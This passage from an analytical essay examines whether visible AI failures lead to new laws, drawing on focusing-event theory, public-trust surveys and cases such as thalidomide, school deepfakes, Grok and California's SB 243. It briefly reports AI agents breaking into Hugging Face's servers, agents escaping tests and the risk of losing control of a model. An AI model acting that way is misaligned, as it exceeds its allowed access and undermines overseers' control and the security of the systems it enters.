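The federal government has also tried to stop states from acting. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court. Moses reports that California's laws are among the task force's targets and expects the federal government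 to resist any binding safety requirement. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when California was planning to strengthen it.

The EU has wavered too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It cited a lack of technical standards, while critics saw the proposal as a concession to industry. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on time.

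Governments have meanwhile continued to buy AI products. In September 2025, 11 weeks after Grok praised Hitler, the US government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each over 18 months. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to charge $1 per agency. At those prices, a purchase is weak evidence that an agency trusts the supplier. Agencies can also restrict how their staff use a chatbot, which they cannot do for the public. But these deals make it hard to argue that governments as a whole have lost trust in AI companies.

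### Whether people trust governments to regulate AI

These laws give authorities more power over companies, but the public may not trust those authorities. In a 2025 Pew survey described by Stanford HAI, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. In an earlier Ipsos survey that asked about regulating AI "responsibly", only 31 percent trusted the government, so the wording seems to matter.

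Pew also found that across 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Among Americans, 43 percent trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own government. People in Germany and the Netherlands were among the most trusting of the EU, and those in Italy, where a regulator had acted against ChatGPT, were among the least. The survey can't show whether the regulator's order affected Italians' trust, and they may distrust the EU for reasons unrelated to AI.

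People can support AI regulation without trusting the government that makes the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. It was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, but neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies made a significant difference.

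Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure each one's effect. Putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, while putting governments in charge raised it by only about 3. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people preferred government control, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies.

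Distrust of companies therefore does not seem to make people want regulation, at least in comparisons between individuals. The study does not show what happens after a failure, because researchers surveyed people only once. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that views of AI regulation may respond to prominent events, as views of nuclear power have. If they are right, a failure could increase demand for rules by making AI seem more dangerous, even if trust in the company responsible stayed the same.

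## When a failure leads to a new law

Political scientists have studied for decades how disasters change laws. Their work supports a narrower claim than the common expectation among people who worry about AI, which is that governments will act after a sufficiently visible failure, sometimes called a "warning shot". If that expectation is right, weak rules are a temporary problem, because the next disaster will create the political will for strong ones.

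### Focusing events, policy windows and the attention cycle

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, disasters that push a problem onto the political agenda. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote his definition of a potential focusing event in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or community.

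Petridou and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance whether such an event will affect the agenda. This makes it hard to test the popular claim that a sufficiently visible failure leads to a new law. If a failure counts as "sufficiently visible" only once a law has followed, the claim is true by definition. A fair test would measure a failure's visibility before checking whether a law followed.

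Fame alone does not seem to be enough for a failure to lead to a new law. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and outrage at the visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was also famous, but its effects were intangible and politicians were already divided over nuclear power, and it had less concrete results.

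John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain the difference. It describes three "streams" that flow through politics separately. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the problem stream, in which people come to see a situation as something policymakers should address, and the policy stream, in which specialists develop proposals. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. When all three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly.

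Kingdon called the people who use such a window to attach their solution to the new problem "policy entrepreneurs". According to Petridou and colleagues, one requirement for their success is having the solution ready before they draw attention to the problem. A senator who starts drafting a bill on the day of a disaster may finish after attention has faded.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) explains why the public moves on, describing an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is briefly confident that someone can solve it. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place.

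Downs thought the excitement was still useful, because institutions created at the peak almost always survive and the problem receives more attention afterwards than before. He limited the theory to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Harm from chatbots fits this description fairly well, since most users aren't obviously harmed and many find the product useful. But Downs supported his theory with examples from American domestic politics and did not test it statistically.

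### The argument and its model case

Together, these theories suggest what has to happen for a visible failure to produce a strong law:

1. The failure holds attention long enough for lawmakers to act.
2. People blame it on missing or weak rules.
3. Someone has a workable proposal ready, and sponsors to push it.
4. Support for the proposal outlasts the opposition.

If each of the four conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of being met, all four would be met only 24 percent of the time. In practice, the conditions are not independent. For example, the death of a child holds attention and also makes a bill harder to oppose.

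The US drug law of 1962 is a classic example. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, but the industry was weakening it. On 15 July 1962 *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly demanding better evidence of its safety. Eighty-seven days later, President Kennedy signed a law based on Kefauver's bill.

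The law's best-known provision required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which did not address the disaster, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. Kelsey had also stopped it under the existing rules. The case did expose a gap, because the manufacturer had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and the new law tightened control of such trials. Congress dropped Kefauver's proposals for lowering drug prices. The disaster gave his bill the votes it needed, but much of the law's content came from a campaign that had started before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

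### Who keeps the attention alive

Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, drew a lot of attention in February 2023 for behavior such as declaring its love to a user, but no comparable law followed. Microsoft ended the episode within about ten days by limiting the length of chats. There was no injured person with a reason to keep calling lawmakers, and nobody had a bill that addressed this kind of behavior.

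The school deepfakes of the same year had a different aftermath. In October 2023, Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that AI-generated fake nude images of its female students had circulated among their classmates. A 14-year-old who said she was one of more than 30 victims started a website and a charity. Richards and colleagues describe how she and her mother met lawmakers and campaigned in Washington. A victim who keeps returning to the same offices can hold a legislator's attention for much longer than the few weeks that newspapers spend on a story. Megan Garcia campaigned in a similar way in California after suing Character.AI over her son's death.

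### Blaming the rules

The Westfield case also shows how people come to blame a failure on missing rules. The first response Richards and colleagues found was a parent's letter urging other parents to demand more from the school, although the incident had happened over the summer and off school grounds. Police investigated but had not recovered any images. The US Justice Department claimed that existing child pornography law covered such pictures, but it could not point to a single prosecution for AI images. It was therefore debatable whether a rule was missing, but the victims had no practical remedy, and that was enough to persuade lawmakers.

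Richards and colleagues suggest that this lack of recourse drove the demand for legislation, because people had no known developer to blame. New Jersey made it a crime to create or share such deepfakes in April 2025. In Congress, Representatives Joe Morelle and Tom Kean Jr. reintroduced an earlier bill against intimate deepfakes, but Congress instead passed the Take It Down Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in June 2024 after a similar case at a Texas school. The House vote was 409 to 2, and President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025.

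The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Richards and colleagues had observed that public debate over deepfakes focused on punishing perpetrators and overlooked how social media companies help to conceal them. The removal requirement partly addresses the platforms' role, but the Act places no duty on the companies that make the image tools. Platforms also had a year to prepare, so X did not yet have to comply with the removal requirement when Grok generated images there that undressed women and children in January 2026.

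People can also blame a failure on something other than weak safety rules. After Gemini drew Black Nazis and Vikings in February 2024, Google blamed its tuning and testing, while many conservatives blamed its politics. Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", adopted the conservatives' explanation. It cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A supplier can satisfy the neutrality standard partly by disclosing its system prompt or evaluations.

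The order came 15 days after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but it did not mention Grok. Officials chose an older failure that fitted their existing views over a newer, more offensive one that did not. Visibility cannot explain that choice. The order would probably not exist if Trump had lost the 2024 election.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed survey interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The survey did not ask about failures, and the model does not establish causation because the researchers fixed some directions of influence in advance, for example by not letting views on AI affect party preference. Still, the results fit the idea that the same failure will produce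 different demands from people with different politics.

### Laws waiting for a scandal

Governments reacted to Grok's sexualised images within weeks, largely because they had already done the drafting. The UK Parliament had made it an offence in June 2025 to create intimate images of someone without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026, five weeks after the surge of images began. Ministers had also announced on 18 December 2025, two weeks before the surge, that they would ban "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people in photos. In January they promised to add the ban to a crime bill already before Parliament.

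The scandal sped up these measures but did not start them. Their scope reflected campaigners' earlier focus on small apps that do nothing but undress people. The chair of a parliamentary committee asked whether a ban on such apps would cover Grok, which can do many other things. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The same package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

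A bill that is ready when a scandal breaks can also fail to become law in time. In January 2024, days after fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread across X, US senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that July, but the House let it lapse. The Senate did not pass it again until the Grok scandal 18 months later, when it did so without opposition on 13 January 2026.

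### What opposition removes

California's SB 243 shows that lawmakers can respond to a failure without a finished proposal, but may give up a lot before the bill passes. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued Character.AI, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable user could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

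Earlier versions of SB 243 would have required outside audits and restricted the unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged. Legislators removed both provisions, and some children's groups withdrew their support. On the day he signed the bill, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stronger bill prompted by the same deaths. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Newsom argued that it could amount to a complete ban for minors.

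More bills followed SB 243. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in Congress, which would bar minors from AI companions altogether. In January 2026, Washington state legislators took up a companion chatbot bill at their governor's request, and Padilla proposed a four-year ban on toys containing such chatbots. This pattern fits Downs's account of what survives a wave of attention better than the idea of a single window that opens and shuts, because sponsors can build on a modest law when the next case arrives.

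### How long the laws took

| Failure | In the news | What followed | Time between | Text drafted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | July 1962 in the US | Drug law, October 1962 | Under 3 months | Yes |
| Grok's sexualised images | 31 December 2025 | UK offence takes effect, February 2026 | 5 weeks | Yes |
| Garcia lawsuit | October 2024 | SB 243, October 2025 | 12 months | No |
| Gemini's images | February 2024 | "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | 17 months | No |
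| School deepfakes | Autumn 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | About 19 months | Only a rival bill |
| Sydney | February 2023 | No comparable law | | No |

The two fastest responses were the two for which the legal text had already been written. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since a minister can bring an existing offence into force much faster than a legislature can pass a bill. The selection also favours failures that led to a law, because they are easier to find. The AI Incident Database adds hundreds of incidents a year, and very few of them have led to a law.

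The table does not measure how strong the laws are either. None of the table's AI measures requires a company to prove that a product is safe before releasing it, as the United States requires for drugs. Visible failures have produced laws about particular harms, mostly involving sexual images or children.

### Fitting the last failure

Critics of legislating after scandals argue that lawmakers write rules for the failure they have just seen. The three-hour reminder in SB 243 applies to minors, although several of the people whose families later sued OpenAI were adults. The Take It Down Act deals with images after someone has published them. Neither law will help if the next serious failure involves an AI agent that empties bank accounts.

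But a scandal can also produce a general rule. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. A drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The law passed in 1938 required manufacturers to show that any new drug was safe before they sold it, whereas a narrower law would have banned only the solvent. More than two decades later, Kelsey used that requirement against thalidomide, which posed a danger nobody in 1938 had imagined. Whether a law addresses only the last failure depends on the proposal its sponsors have ready. If they have prepared a general duty to test products, a scandal can get it passed.

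### Boredom or a spiral of distrust

Repeated incidents may also dull attention. On Downs's account, the tenth chatbot scandal should attract less interest than the first. Official reactions to Grok instead grew stronger with each of its three scandals between May 2025 and January 2026. But the later failures were also worse, so officials may have been reacting to their severity rather than their number. It is also regulators' job to keep watching a company after the public has lost interest.

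A mathematical model starts from the opposite assumption, that one controversy makes the next more likely. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) develops the model to find when public trust in government uses of AI would collapse. One part describes how trust spreads, with each person's trust depending at each step on the trust of the people around them, their own initial view and the controversies they perceive. In the other part, how often controversies occur depends on a constant background rate, past levels of trust and earlier controversies, with older influences gradually fading.

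Trust is stable if a disturbance shrinks from one step to the next. With only one person in the model, the disturbance is eventually multiplied at each step by

λ = ½ [ aw + γ + β + √((aw − γ − β)² + 4αb) ]

Here aw is the weight of social influence, γ is how much of the past persists, β is how strongly controversies feed on earlier ones, α is the effect of trust on controversy, and b is the effect of controversy on trust. This formula applies when αb is positive. The disturbance fades if λ is below 1 and grows without limit if λ is above 1. For a network of people, the same test applies to the spectral radius of a matrix, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue.

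Suppose aw is 0.65, γ is 0.5 and αb is 0.0015, close to the values in the simulations. If β is 0.4, λ is about 0.91, and only about 37 percent of the disturbance remains after ten steps. If β is 0.5, λ is just over 1 and the disturbance never fades. A modest increase in how much controversies reinforce one another can therefore make the system unstable. In simulations with ten people, a network split into two echo chambers became unstable at a slightly lower β than one with random connections.

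Lai and colleagues describe a spiral of distrust in which controversies reduce trust and lower trust brings more controversy, but their simulations do not show it. In their runs α was zero or positive, so higher trust never reduced controversy and usually increased it. In the runs that varied β, b was also positive, so controversies raised trust, and the two grew together without limit. The threshold still holds, because λ depends on α multiplied by b, and the product is the same if both are negative. However, the system stayed stable at every value of α from 0 to 0.5, so the supposed link from trust to controversy had little to do with the instability.

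Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model against real data. Nobody has measured β for AI scandals, so the model cannot show how close the public is to a collapse of trust. It also leaves out laws and regulators, which they plan to add. For now, the model precisely describes one possible public reaction, and the boredom that Downs described is another.

### A failure that leaves time to respond

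The most serious objection to waiting for a warning is that the first major failure may not be survivable. Legislatures could still respond after thalidomide harmed thousands of children, but they might not be able to if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic or its developer lost control of it. Delay matters even in milder cases, because if a law takes 12 to 19 months to pass, companies will release several generations of models in the meantime.

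Smaller failures will probably come before a large one, as they have so far, which makes it less dangerous to wait for a failure before passing a law. Agents broke into a few companies' systems in 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and governments had a chance to act. Lawmakers can also shorten the delay after a failure by drafting rules in advance and setting conditions that bring them into force, much as British ministers could activate an offence that Parliament had already passed. Waiting is still not justified, because a small failure is a useful warning only if it resembles the large one, and developers cannot be sure that a more capable model will fail in the same way.

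### When there is no victim and no agreed cause

AI safety failures in general are harder to turn into law than deepfakes are. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the event met Birkland's definition because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could follow. But the main victim was a technology company that had some private code copied, and no bereaved parent could go to Washington to explain what had happened. In this respect the break-in was more like Three Mile Island than the *Exxon Valdez*.

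The cause of such a break-in is also open to dispute, as Anthropic's revised account of its own agents' behaviour showed. If a badly isolated test was to blame, the remedy is proper isolation, but if the fault lay in the models' behaviour, lawmakers might need to restrict how companies train or release them. Opponents can use this disagreement to argue that a bill addresses the wrong cause. Sponsors can partly avoid this by requiring outside audits and incident reports, which are useful under either explanation. California asked agencies to consider both in its order of September 2026.

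Some dangers may never produce a sudden event. Petridou and colleagues distinguish fast-burning crises from creeping ones. If companies gradually hand decisions to systems that nobody can check, there may be no particular day when this becomes news. A political strategy that relies on a focusing event does little against such a danger.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

Kingdon's politics stream has now changed in the United States, where Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the elections and groups that favour safety rules did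 well, which suggests that opposition may be easier to outlast than it was in 2025.

Voters do not seem to have pushed for a new law by punishing companies for their AI agents' behaviour. Transformer found that AI apparently did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates campaigned much more on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots than on agents escaping from tests. A bill to protect children therefore starts with a clearer problem, known victims and state laws to copy. A bill on loss of control can draw on existing proposals, including the parts of SB 1047 that California is now reconsidering, but not on an incident that most voters know about.

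Either bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, and his December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety laws from the federal preemption it proposed. He has given no similar sign of support for binding rules on the most capable models. If Congress does pass such rules in 2027, the change of majority will explain it at least as well as the Hugging Face break-in.
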